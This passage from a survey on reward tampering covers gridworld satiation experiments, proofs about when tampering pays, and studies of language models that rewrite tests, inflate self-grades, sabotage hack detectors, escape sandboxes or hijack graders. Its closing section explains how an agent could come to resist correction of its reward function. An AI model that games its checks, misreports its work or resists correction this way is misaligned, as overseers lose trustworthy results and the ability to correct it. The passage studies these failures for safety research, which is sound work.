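Looking further ahead can make the accident unnecessary. If the robot correctly predicts the reward of 1 for each step with a covered sensor, and uses its learned value only after h steps, its score for covering the sensor becomes

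$$9 - (10 - \hat V)\,0.9^h$$

where $\hat V$ is the learned value of the covered state. With $\hat V$ = 7.2, the score passes 8 once the robot looks 10 steps ahead. With $\hat V$ = 2, the robot must look 20 steps ahead. In either case it would choose to tamper without ever having received reward for it. The learned value matters less as h grows, because predicted rewards make up more of the score.

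The same ability would let a robot foresee that covering the sensor would change its values. Turner expects the robot would then avoid tampering, but it would go ahead if predicted rewards influenced its choice more than its learned values did.

### What each kind of agent needs

The table assumes that a tampering route exists and that tampering has the higher return.

| Agent | What selects its actions | What it needs in order to choose tampering |
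|---|---|---|
| Policy-gradient agent that can't see its past rewards | Tendencies that training strengthened | Reward for tampering during training, or for something similar enough to generalise |
| Policy-gradient agent with a memory of its rewards | A learned response to recent rewards and clues | Training in which the best source of reward varied, then a reward from tampering or a clue that it pays |
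| Value-based agent | The highest estimated value | Enough experience of tampering, or of something similar, for its estimate to exceed that of the task |
| Planner that relies mainly on learned values | Learned values of the states it predicts | A high learned value for the tampered state, usually from experience |
| Planner that relies mainly on predicted rewards | The predicted sum of future rewards | A correct model of the route and its reward, and a long enough lookahead, but no experience of tampering |

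## When learning fails to find the better-paying task

An agent that learns by trial and error may fail to find a way of tampering that would have increased its observed reward. It can also fail to learn the task, even when doing the task would give it the most observed reward. Chase Metoyer's *Satisfied, Not Solving* describes agents that would have received the most reward by tampering once or twice and then finishing the task. They learned neither to do the task nor to tamper particularly well.

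### A reward that runs out

Metoyer asked whether limiting the total reward from a signal protects the signal from exploitation. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* supports the idea, arguing that an agent with a target, such as making 100 paperclips, will settle down once it reaches that target and has less reason to go to extremes.

The signal in the study is a satiation reward, which works like the relief of hunger. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) proposed this kind of reward as a model of animal behaviour. It defines "drive" as the distance between an animal's internal state and its ideal state, and reward as a fall in drive.

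Metoyer's agent has three needs: to see new views, to pick up objects and to open doors. Each need is a number from 0 to 1 and starts every episode at 0.5. The drive D is the sum of their squares, and the reward is the amount by which it falls:

$$D_t = h_{1,t}^2 + h_{2,t}^2 + h_{3,t}^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_t = D_t - D_{t+1}$$

The starting drive is therefore 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. Picking up a key at the start removes the second need and gives a reward of about 0.25. A new view lowers the first need by 0.1 and gives a reward of about 0.09. All three needs also grow a little on every step, which gives the agent negative reward.

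In some runs the agent has an extra action that resets all three needs to zero. Taking it on the first step yields 0.75. Resetting the needs is reward-input tampering because the reward function takes the need levels as input.

The two tasks come from MiniGrid, a collection of small gridworlds. In DoorKey, the agent picks up a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal. Farama Foundation's *Door Key* calls this hard for classical algorithms because the reward is sparse. In KeyCorridor, the agent uses a key to unlock a door, then picks up a ball. Success at step t earns a reward of 1 − 0.9t/T, where T is the time limit of 640 steps in DoorKey and 270 in KeyCorridor, and failure earns 0. The agent's observed reward is the task reward plus the satiation reward. The agent sees only a 7 × 7 patch of the board.

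### Why satiation cannot pay more than 0.75

Without discounting, the satiation rewards over an episode of T steps add up to

$$(D_0 - D_1) + (D_1 - D_2) + \dots + (D_{T-1} - D_T) = D_0 - D_T$$

Every drive between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The final drive can't be negative, so the total can't exceed the starting drive of 0.75.

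With discounting, the drives no longer cancel completely. The first reward contains −D₁ and the second, after discounting, contains +γD₁, which leaves −(1 − γ)D₁. The same happens to each later drive, with an extra factor of γ for every step. The last drive appears only once. The discounted total is therefore

$$G = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\left(D_1 + \gamma D_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-2}D_{T-1}\right) - \gamma^{T-1}D_T$$

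This can't be more than $D_0$, which is 0.75, because every other term subtracts zero or more. The cap also holds with tampering, because a reset only makes the next drive zero, which the formula already allows. An agent that pressed the reset on every step would get exactly 0.75, all of it from the first press.

An episode that fails the task earns no task reward, so its return is at most 0.75. Any route that solves the task and returns more than 0.75 is therefore better than any failed episode.

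To check that such routes exist, Metoyer found the shortest solution to each of 200 layouts per task, then added a reset at the start and, where it helped, a second one just before the goal. At γ = 0.99, the best of these routes on each layout returned at least 1.462. For example, the longest DoorKey solution takes 26 steps. If the agent resets first, it gets 0.75 at once and a task reward of 0.96 at the end, which is worth 0.74 after discounting. The total is 1.49, which the growth of the needs reduces slightly.

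### What the trained agents did

Metoyer trained the agents with PPO for two million steps per run. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains that PPO limits each update by clipping, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability beyond a set proportion. PPO strengthens actions according to their advantage, which is how much better they turned out than the agent's value estimate. Normalisation, an optional setting, rescales the advantages within each small batch of experience.

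A run counts as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes near the end of training. The returns are medians from replaying the DoorKey agents on the same 200 layouts.

| Task | Need growth per step | Normalisation | Solved without reset action | Solved with reset action | Return with reset action | Steps spent on reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0.694 | 6.1% |
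| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0.710 | 9.6% |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0.723 | 27.0% |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0.702 | 18.9% |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | – | – |

Across all DoorKey runs, the agents solved the task in 2 of 80 runs with the reset action and 71 of 80 without it. Agents with the reset action got less than half the return available to them. Getting the key was rarely the obstacle, since they managed it in 73–92% of episodes. The door was, as they unlocked it in just 14–17%, and most episodes ran almost to the time limit.

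Metoyer cautions against reading these figures as evidence that the agents learned to prefer tampering, because their policies stayed close to random. Entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices, is at most 1.946 with seven actions. Median entropy was between 1.84 and 1.94 in the DoorKey runs with the reset action, and between 0.07 and 1.14 in the runs without it. A completely random agent would press the reset on 14.3% of steps. The trained agents pressed it less often than that when needs grew slowly and more often when needs grew quickly.

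Pressing at random earns most of the satiation reward. If only resets relieved the needs, an agent choosing all seven actions equally often would get a discounted return of about 0.69 at the slower growth rate and 0.55 at the faster one. At the slower rate, two million steps of training had therefore achieved almost nothing. At the faster rate, the agents had apparently learned to time their presses better, but they still fell short of the 0.75 they could have earned by pressing on every step. An agent with a strong preference for tampering would have found that policy easily.

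The satiation reward helped agents solve the task until they could reset it. In DoorKey with normalisation on, agents trained on the task reward alone solved the task in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the satiation reward at the slower growth rate raised the number of solved runs to 20, but also adding the reset action reduced it to 1.

Of the 80 DoorKey agents with the reset action, 79 reached the goal at least once, typically within the first 30,000 steps, so lack of contact with the goal doesn't explain the failure. Two went on to solve the task, and only 7 of the other 77 showed clear signs of partly learning it before they declined. Metoyer suggests that the frequent, prompt reward from resets overwhelms the occasional reward for reaching the goal, particularly when normalisation puts both on a common scale. This explanation is untested, and turning normalisation off can't settle it, because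 without it agents trained on the task reward alone failed in all 20 runs.

### Charging for each reset

Metoyer next subtracted a fixed amount from the reward each time the agent pressed the reset. These runs used DoorKey with the slower growth rate and normalisation on.

| Cost per press | Runs solved | Steps spent on reset | Median episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 635 steps |
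| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 627 steps |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 35 steps |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% | 22 steps |

In the small-maze calculation described earlier, an optimal agent stops tampering once the penalty per press exceeds 0.0114. At a penalty of 0.01, it would still press once and then reach the goal, but most of the trained agents kept pressing and never learned the task. At 0.1, all 20 trained agents solved the task, and only 7 still pressed the reset at least once per episode on average. Metoyer had expected much the same result as at 0.01, with 17 agents tampering and only 3 solving the task.

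This may be because an untrained agent presses far more often than an optimal one. With a penalty of 0.01 per press, an agent that presses on every seventh step loses about 0.14 in discounted return, so random pressing still gains more than it loses. With a penalty of 0.1, it loses about 1.4, nearly twice the most that satiation can return. If so, a designer should set the penalty according to how often the agent presses early in training, as well as what an optimal agent would gain. Metoyer tested no penalties between 0.01 and 0.1, so the point at which learning recovers is unknown.

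A penalty may stop the exploit without getting the agent to complete the whole task. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) trained a value-based agent to clean up four pieces of dirt. The agent could take dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug, and its sensor counted both as clean. It hid two pieces and delivered none. After retraining with a penalty of 2 for hiding dirt and with examples of honest cleaning, it hid none but delivered only two pieces. Osei's agent gave up little or no observed reward by hiding dirt, while the DoorKey agents gave up more than half of theirs by failing at the task.

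Both experiments also depend on the designer knowing exactly which action is the exploit, because a designer can't penalise an action without knowing that it tampers with the reward.

### Farming, and a formula that failed

Metoyer distinguishes tampering from "farming", a form of reward hacking in which the agent repeats a rewarded event in the world. In DoorKey, for example, an agent can repeatedly drop the key and pick it up again, relieving the same need each time. The farming experiments left out the reset action.

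With normalisation on, none of 20 agents farmed when needs grew by 1/160 per step, 9 did at 1/40, and 18 did at 1/30. With normalisation off, none farmed the satiation reward at the rates tested. Farming gave a poor discounted return, which averaged −0.94 at a growth rate of 1/20 because the farmers' other two needs stayed near the maximum.

Metoyer had tried to predict farming from a "temptation" score:

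$$E = c \cdot F(g, \gamma)$$

Here c is the weight on the satiation reward, g is the growth rate, and F is the discounted drive an agent saves by repeatedly dropping and picking up the key instead of relieving the need once. If the formula were right, two settings with the same E would produce similar amounts of farming.

| Setting | E | Predicted farmers out of 10 | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 1/40, γ = 0.99, c = 1 | 0.764 | 2–8 | 7 |
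| Same, with γ = 0.95 | 0.281 | 0–2 | 7 |
| Same, with c = 0.5 | 0.382 | 0–1 | 3 |
| g = 1/80, γ = 0.99, c = 1 | 0.593 | 1–4 | 0 |
| Same, with c = 1.29 | 0.764 | 2–8 | 0 |
| g = 1/20, γ = 0.99, c = 1 | 0.870 | 6–10 | 10 |

Only the growth rate had the predicted effect. Lowering γ should have nearly eliminated farming, but it made no difference. Ten runs per setting is a small sample, but in these experiments lowering γ would not have helped a designer prevent farming. The formula describes what an agent could gain by farming, and these agents farmed even though the task would have given them a higher return.

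Metoyer also suspected that agents settled into farming before they had found the goal, but the results did not support this explanation either. When some agents started in the goal room early in training, 10 of 20 still farmed, compared with 9 of 20 without this help. Metoyer had also predicted that farming would persist in KeyCorridor, but it did not. The results did not support 9 of the study's 23 hypotheses. Metoyer set out most of the hypotheses before the runs that tested them, but tested a few on logs from runs that had already finished.

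### How far the result extends

The worlds are tiny, and nearly every run used the same PPO settings, including a small bonus for keeping the policy random. Metoyer didn't vary the bonus, although it could matter a great deal for agents that stayed close to random.

The return calculations came after the experiments and cover only 200 layouts per task. They assume an agent that can see the whole board, so the best policy for an agent with a 7 × 7 view may return less than 1.462. It would probably still return more than 0.75, because agents with the same view solved DoorKey in about 20 steps without the reset action, and at that speed the discounted task reward alone is about 0.80.

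A different algorithm might have learned the task. Fallahiarezoodar and Zhu (2026), in *PPO vs. SAC*, trained a simulated two-armed space robot to reach a pair of targets. PPO succeeded in 7.4% of episodes and SAC in 78.6%. The robot trained with PPO hovered near the targets and collected small rewards for being close. Fallahiarezoodar and Zhu attribute the difference to SAC storing past experience, which lets it learn from rare successes many times, while PPO soon discards them.

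The parallel with DoorKey is imperfect because hovering earned more without discounting, typically returning 1,424 against 347 for SAC. But at γ = 0.97, hovering for roughly 2.5 per step is worth about 83, and the bonus of 300 for finishing is worth more than that when the robot is within about 40 steps of success. When Fallahiarezoodar and Zhu retrained PPO at γ = 0.97, it still succeeded only 4% of the time, though they tried this in just one run.

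The closest parallel that Metoyer names is the work of Çağatan and Zhao, who also trained smaller language models on their text gridworlds. In a boat-racing game, the models stepped back and forth over one arrow instead of completing laps, and a bonus for randomness either made no difference or wrecked the training. But these models gave up very little observed reward. The larger ones levelled off at about 22, while an untrained model that did complete laps scored about 24. In a second game, which penalised a shortcut only when a supervisor was present, the exploit earned more reward than the safe route.

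## Language models that can raise their own scores

Reinforcement learning on a language model usually means giving it a prompt, scoring its response and making high-scoring responses more likely. Some models can alter the scoring program, and some supply the score themselves. These models can tamper with little or no preparation, unlike an agent that has to cross a board to reach a switch.

### A proof that covers every discount factor

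*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, by David Africa and Hans Ting, combines a short proof with an experiment on two language models. The proof concerns an agent whose observed reward lies between 0 and 1, and it makes three assumptions:

- A tampering action $a_w$ gives an expected reward of 1, whatever state follows.
- Every task action gives an expected reward of at most $r_{\text{task}}$, which is less than 1.
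- The action $a_w$ is available in every state.

An agent that takes $a_w$ forever has a return of 1/(1 − γ), which no policy can beat because 1 is the maximum reward. An agent that takes a task action now gets at most $r_{\text{task}}$ for this step. Even if it does as well as possible afterwards, its later rewards add at most γ/(1 − γ). Since 1/(1 − γ) equals 1 + γ/(1 − γ), the difference is

$$Q^*(s,a_w) - Q^*(s,a_{\text{task}}) \;\ge\; 1 - r_{\text{task}} \;>\; 0$$

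The terms in γ cancel, so tampering is optimal for every γ below 1. If the task gives a reward of at most 0.8 per step, spending one step on it reduces the agent's return by at least 0.2, whatever the value of γ.

The result depends mostly on the third assumption, which lets the agent collect a reward of 1 in every state, even one where the operators have caught it and switched it off. Detection and punishment therefore can't affect its choice. By contrast, in the earlier example with r = 0.8 and γ = 0.99, a 0.25% chance per step of permanent shutdown was enough to make the task the better choice. The first assumption also removes any delay between the action and the full reward. Without these assumptions, the general comparison of returns applies and γ matters again.

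Developers can often make the tampering action unavailable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes testing a model's code in a separate environment, so that changes the model makes to its own workspace don't carry over directly to the grader.

### The self-grading experiment

Africa and Ting built a setting where the assumptions hold by design. The model writes an answer, then a grade from 0 to 1, and the grade becomes its reward. A false grade is reward-input tampering because the reward function copies the number it receives.

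They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, two fairly small open models, on three tasks. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news articles in one sentence. For the summaries, the external score was ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference version. Training used REINFORCE for 500 rounds, cycling through 100 examples, under three conditions:

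- **Control:** the model gives no grade, and the external score sets the reward.
- **Honest:** the model grades itself, but the external score still sets the reward.
- **Selfgrade:** the model's own grade sets the reward.

On summarisation, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 in the Selfgrade condition, where the model's own grades set the reward, while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the Control condition, both were about 0.20. Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average accuracy, reached about 0.92 on summarisation and 0.20 on sentiment in the Selfgrade condition. In the Honest condition, where a high grade did not increase the reward, inflation was still about 0.55 on summarisation but near zero or negative on the other two tasks.

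Control over the reward therefore explains roughly 0.37 of the 0.92. The model was overconfident by the remaining 0.55 even without any incentive to inflate its grade. Some of that overconfidence may come from ROUGE, which gives a low score to a good summary that uses different words from the reference. Even models trained directly on ROUGE reached only about 0.20. If a model gave a summary with that score a reasonable grade of 0.75, it would appear to inflate its grade by 0.55.

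Africa and Ting suggest that inflation is worse on ambiguous tasks because honest work has a lower expected reward there. A simpler possible explanation is that grades can't exceed 1, so a model that classifies 80% of reviews correctly can inflate its grades by at most 0.20 on average, even if it always gives itself full marks. The lower inflation on sentiment may therefore reflect better answers rather than more honest grading.

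Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades. This is consistent with the lemma, which predicts that grades will be inflated but not that answers will be wrong. In this condition the answer adds nothing to the reward, so training gave Mistral no reason either to do the sums or to stop doing them, and it probably kept an ability it already had. Africa and Ting instead take the accuracy as a sign that capable models may treat the task and tampering as additive sources of reward.

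The experiment shows that REINFORCE quickly finds this form of tampering, which isn't surprising, since an untrained model already sometimes writes high grades. The experiment doesn't test the lemma's claim about γ, because each grade brings one immediate reward and doesn't affect the next prompt, so there is no future reward to discount.

### One score for the whole response

Most language-model training resembles the self-grading experiment in this respect. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the reward often comes only after the last one. The version of REINFORCE that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives for language models uses this reward in place of the return and treats the whole response as one action. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) points out that every token gets the same credit, including those that had nothing to do with the result.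 If a response rewrites a test and contains some good code, a high reward strengthens both.

According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ = 1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the score applies to the complete response, so there is no good reason to give earlier tokens less weight. Discounting per token would also nearly eliminate the reward for a long response, as seen from its start. Solving a hard mathematics problem can take 23,000 tokens, and at γ = 0.999 a reward at the end would be worth about one ten-billionth of its full value at the first token.

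With γ = 1 and one final score, the return is the same however long the response takes. Let s be the model's chance of earning full marks honestly and q its chance of earning them by tampering. If failure earns nothing in either case, tampering has the higher expected return when

$$q > s$$

Preparing to tamper does not reduce a language model's reward as long as the preparation fits within the length limit. Tampering usually affects only one score rather than providing a lasting stream of reward. The main protection is competence at the task, because a model that nearly always succeeds honestly has little to gain from tampering.

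Discounting could matter again for agents that use tools over many turns. If tampering takes $T_w$ turns and the task takes $T$, the condition for tampering becomes $\gamma^{T_w} q > \gamma^{T} s$. Zhang cites coding agents that averaged about 64 turns per problem. If such an agent could tamper in 10 turns, then at γ = 0.99 tampering would give a higher discounted return whenever q exceeded 0.58s. A lower γ would favour tampering more, as it did for Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent.

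Trained models respond to discounting. In *GEM* (2025), a small model guessing a number from 1 to 50 used fewer turns when γ was lower, approaching the optimum of about 5.6. *ProCredit* (2026) found that discounting also shortened an agent's work on medium and hard tasks, and that the agent then succeeded less often on them. Both results show discounting favouring fewer steps, and editing a test often takes fewer steps than solving the problem, though neither result involves tampering.

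Many of the studies below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO in which the model writes several responses to the same prompt. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group has eight responses, success earns 1 and failure 0, and exactly one response succeeds by tampering.

| Honest successes among the other seven | Advantage of the tampering response |
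|---|---|
| 0 | 2.65 |
| 1 | 1.73 |
| 3 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.38 |
| 7 | 0 |

Any honest response that succeeds gets the same advantage as the tampering response. Training therefore barely strengthens tampering on easy problems, but on problems the model can't solve, it strengthens only tampering.

### Models that rewrite their tests during training

The best-known early case of a language model editing its own reward is in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, from agreeing with a user's politics to altering a checklist so that unfinished work appeared complete. They then tested it on a task it had not been trained on, which gave it access to what looked like its own training code. The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in 7 of those it also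 altered the tests that would have exposed the change. A model trained only to be helpful never rewrote its reward in 100,000 trials.

These edits are reward-function tampering, and they were rare. Training had never rewarded them, so the model must have generalised from the milder gaming it had learned. Retraining it not to game the early tasks made tampering less common without eliminating it.

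Later experiments rewarded tampering directly. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems. Code that compiled earned 0.5, and code that passed every test earned 3 more. The models could overwrite the function that ran the tests, though no prompt encouraged them to. Training went through the same phases in five repetitions for each model:

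1. For about 10 steps, many responses replaced the tests, but with real checks that the model's own code then failed.
2. Until about step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success.
3. After that, they replaced the tests with ones that always passed, and this came to dominate.

Wu and Tang call the first phase failed hacking, but it may have been more innocent. Programmers often write tests alongside their code, and a model trying to cheat has little reason to write a test it can fail. The third phase is clearly reward-function tampering.

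The models' return to tampering fits the comparison between q and s. Phi-4-mini kept solving easier problems honestly, while Llama, which solved fewer of them, went back to rewriting the tests. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models switched to tampering.

A model may also miss a tampering route that would increase its reward. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both the file containing the problem and the file containing the checker. Altering the checker is reward-function tampering. Altering the target to match an easy sum is reward-input tampering, because the checker is intact but receives a false problem.

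Only two of the eight models trained on this game learned to cheat. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* likewise reports that reinforcement learning alone failed to produce reward hacking, mainly in Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters.

Khalifa and colleagues then trained the models that hadn't cheated to imitate 15,599 solutions by a stronger model. About 1.2% of these solutions cheated. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96% of problems, though Llama-3.1-8B still almost never did. When the researchers removed the cheating examples, Qwen2.5-7B hardly cheated and its average true reward settled at about 0.78. Tampering had the higher return in both cases, since doing it reliably would have earned 1, but the model needed the examples to discover it.

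Qwen2.5-7B almost always cheated by altering the checker, while Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to cheat without examples, altered the target instead. On HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, the trained models could cheat in a different way, by copying expected answers from the visible tests into their code. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B did so in 41% of the solutions that passed those tests, up from 4% before training. This exploits the reward function without altering it, since the tests run correctly but are too few to catch the copied answers.

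Deducting a penalty for cheating from the reward brought Qwen2.5-7B's cheating rate below 20%, and larger penalties worked better. But with a penalty of 0.75, successful cheating still earns 0.25, which is more than honest work earns on average on any problem the model has less than a 25% chance of solving.

### Reward hacking in production training

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, studied coding environments that Anthropic had used to train its production models. They told a model about three ways to fool the graders, either in its prompt or in documents it read during earlier training, and then rewarded it for passing the tests. The model learned to use these methods. Two of them interfere with the test program or its report, which is tampering. The third supplies an answer that passes any comparison, which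 is closer to the line between tampering and exploiting.

The model also began to misbehave in other settings. It cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims. In 12% of trials on one task, it tried to sabotage code meant to detect reward hacking. That sabotage could have weakened later oversight, but it earned no reward in the episode, so the comparison of returns doesn't predict it.

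*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) repeated the experiment with open models. When prompts described the hacks but told the models not to use them, all four models learned to use them in most runs. When the information came only from documents, both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. One Olmo model framed a colleague in 65% of trials of one test but gave misaligned answers in only a few per cent of trials on the others. Both studies told the models about the hacks, so they show what models do with a known opportunity to tamper but don't measure how often models would find one themselves.

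In a larger experiment at Anthropic, researchers trained a model in 80 production environments they knew to be hackable. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting model was willing to tamper with its own reward function. In simulated security tests, it also broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems to steal an answer key. Stealing answers leaves the reward function intact, but in one simulation the model also tried to hijack the grader, which is tampering. Before this training, the model never made such attacks.

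Qi and colleagues found no evidence that the model sought reward beyond the current episode. A model that seeks reward only within the current episode would gain nothing from a long campaign to control all future reward. This limit is only partly reassuring, because an agent's episode can last a hundred turns or more, and the simulated attacks fitted within a single episode.

The model's written reasoning focused strongly on satisfying the grader, which is evidence against extending Turner's argument to language models trained in this way. OpenAI reports that partly trained versions of several frontier models also reason explicitly about what the grader will approve. Its definition of "reward-seeking" includes models that use the grader's approval to protect some other aim, so this reasoning doesn't show that reward is a model's final goal.

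### Tests on finished models

A finished model usually receives no reward during testing, so the score it tries to raise isn't part of any return. These tests show habits the model learned in training. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that tampered by modifying tests or scoring code to get higher scores, and others that obtained an existing solution, which isn't tampering. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces METR figures showing that a model hacked in 80% of runs with the original prompt, and that asking it not to cheat made no difference.

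In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) counted tampering separately from other cheating. In about half of all episodes, agents building machine-learning models tried to alter how their score was calculated or reported. Locking the evaluator stopped this entirely, with a median increase in running time of 25–31%. Locking it would not by itself stop an agent from training on the test data, which raises the score even when the evaluator is intact.

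Other headline rates are less informative about tampering because they combine it with other shortcuts. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, agents took them in 57% of runs. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found rates from 0% to 13.9% across 13 models, on tasks where they could tamper with the evaluation, skip steps or infer answers from nearby information. *EvilGenie* (2025) lets agents either write the expected answers into their code or edit the test files, and checks separately for edited files.

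Much recent cheating consists of looking up existing answers. Rogero cites a review of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a programming benchmark, in which 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution. Protecting the reward function would not have prevented any of these retrievals, because the reward function was working as intended.

Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more. Task difficulty seems to have a more consistent effect. Thaman found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions, where an honest attempt was less likely to succeed.

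## Making the agent judge the future by its present reward function

Locking an evaluator or penalising an exploit works only against tampering routes that the designer has found. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt and colleagues expect a capable enough agent to get around most such defences. They propose changing what the agent maximises instead, so that it gains nothing by altering its reward function even if it can. Under current-reward-function optimisation, the agent predicts the results of each plan and scores them with its present reward function, rather than the one it would have when those results occur.

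### The standard and the changed objective

At step k, the two kinds of agent choose the plan with the highest value of these sums:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=k+1}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,t-k-1}R(S_t;\Theta_t)\Big]}_{\text{standard}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=k+1}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,t-k-1}R(S_t;\Theta_k)\Big]}_{\text{current reward function}}$$

The changed sum differs from the standard one only in the subscript on Θ. It uses the present reward function to score every future state, rather than the reward function in place when that state occurs.

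Suppose a robot gets a reward of 0.8 per step for cleaning. It can also use one unrewarded step to replace its reward function with one that always gives 1. At γ = 0.99, cleaning is worth 80 under both objectives. A standard agent values the replacement at 0.99 × 100 = 99, so it tampers. An agent with the changed objective still scores later steps by its present reward function, which rewards cleaning. At best, it would go on cleaning after the replacement, which is worth 0.99 × 80 = 79.2. This is less than 80 because it loses a step of cleaning, so it doesn't tamper. The result is the same for any γ below 1, however large a reward the new function gives.

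The agent might well score higher if its present reward function gave more reward for the same outcomes. But that function is already fixed when the agent chooses its action, so the action can't affect it.

The idea goes back to the Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites any part of its own code once it has proved the rewrite useful. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, allowed the machine to change even its utility function, but only if the new one is provably better according to the old one. Later work usually cites the 2007 version. The proof requirement protects the utility function but not the reward inputs, which the typical utility function in the design adds up. Schmidhuber mentions environments where endlessly repeating one pleasure-giving action maximises reward, so the machine may delete most of its own software.

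Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proved that an agent which changes itself only for a strict gain, measured by its present utility function, will never change that function. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) dropped the strict-gain condition and showed that even an agent that breaks ties arbitrarily makes only harmless changes to itself, provided it predicts their effects correctly. Their model lets the agent make any change to itself at any step, so the result doesn't depend on tampering being difficult.

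An agent that judges the future by its present reward function has to predict states and then run that function on them, including states that have never occurred, whereas a standard planner can learn to predict rewards directly. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) notes that this is easiest when the agent knows the reward function's settings. If the reward comes from a person's ratings, the designer would need a model of the ratings that the agent can run on imagined situations.

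### When the goal changes between steps

An agent that always uses its present reward function changes its goal whenever that function changes, so it may undo its own work. On the rocks-and-diamonds board, it might push rocks into the goal area for several steps and then, once the user corrects the reward function, clear them out to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this time-inconsistency. They describe two agent designs that both score the future with the present reward function but predict different futures.

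A change-planning agent, called "TI-considering", predicts how a new reward function would alter its later behaviour. It works out what it would do at the last step under each possible reward function, uses that to choose its action at the step before, and continues back to the present. The cleaning robot would foresee that it has no reason to clean once every action gives a reward of 1. If it expects to stop cleaning, it scores replacing its reward function at 0 instead of 79.2.

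This gives the agent a reason to protect its present function. In the causal influence diagram, the relevant path is

$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$$

where the agent at step 1 scores $R_3$ with $\Theta_1$. By keeping $\Theta_2$ the same, it makes sure that its next action serves its present goal. The 2016 paper by Everitt and colleagues illustrates this with a chess agent that finds a bug in its text interface and can set its utility function to 1 for every situation. A standard agent would do so. A change-planning agent would not, because its later self would then play worse chess.

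The same reasoning makes the agent resist correction. If its reward function is wrong and its designer tries to repair it, the agent judges the repair by the faulty function and treats it as sabotage. The 2016 paper describes two other risks. An agent whose utility function is supposed to improve as it learns may modify itself to stop learning, and an agent that explores at random may remove the exploration because it lowers the expected return. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues more generally that if human enforcement stands between an agent and its goal, the agent has an incentive to modify the enforcement.

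A change-ignoring (or "TI-ignoring") agent plans as if its present reward function would govern all its later actions, even though each action will follow whatever function is in force by then. The cleaning robot would predict a return of 80 whether or not its operators were about to change its function, so it has no reason to stop or encourage them.

The drawback is that a change-ignoring agent is careless with its own reward function. Suppose a shortcut saves the robot one step but damages the memory that holds its reward function. A change-ignoring robot would take the shortcut, because it expects to go on cleaning as before. A change-planning robot would see that the damage could make it lose the whole return of 80. According to the 2016 paper, the main risk is self-damage for the agent that ignores change and resistance to modification for the agent that plans for it.

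The 2016 paper calls the two designs "realistic" and "ignorant", while Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, call them "self-corruption aware" and "self-corruption unaware". Everitt and colleagues later concluded that the choice between them depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. A designer who suspects that the first reward function is wrong, as first attempts often are, has good reason to prefer the agent that ignores change.

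### Private, uninformative and state-based reward functions

The guarantees rest on three assumptions, each of which rules out some arrows in the diagram.

- The reward function is *private*: it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if others can read it. An agent might then change its reward function to convince them that it will cooperate, just as a negotiator might gain from a visible commitment.
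- The reward function is *uninformative*: it reveals nothing about how the world will develop. This fails if, for example, the user's reaction to a change would tell the agent something useful. A change-planning agent might then alter its function to see what the user does.
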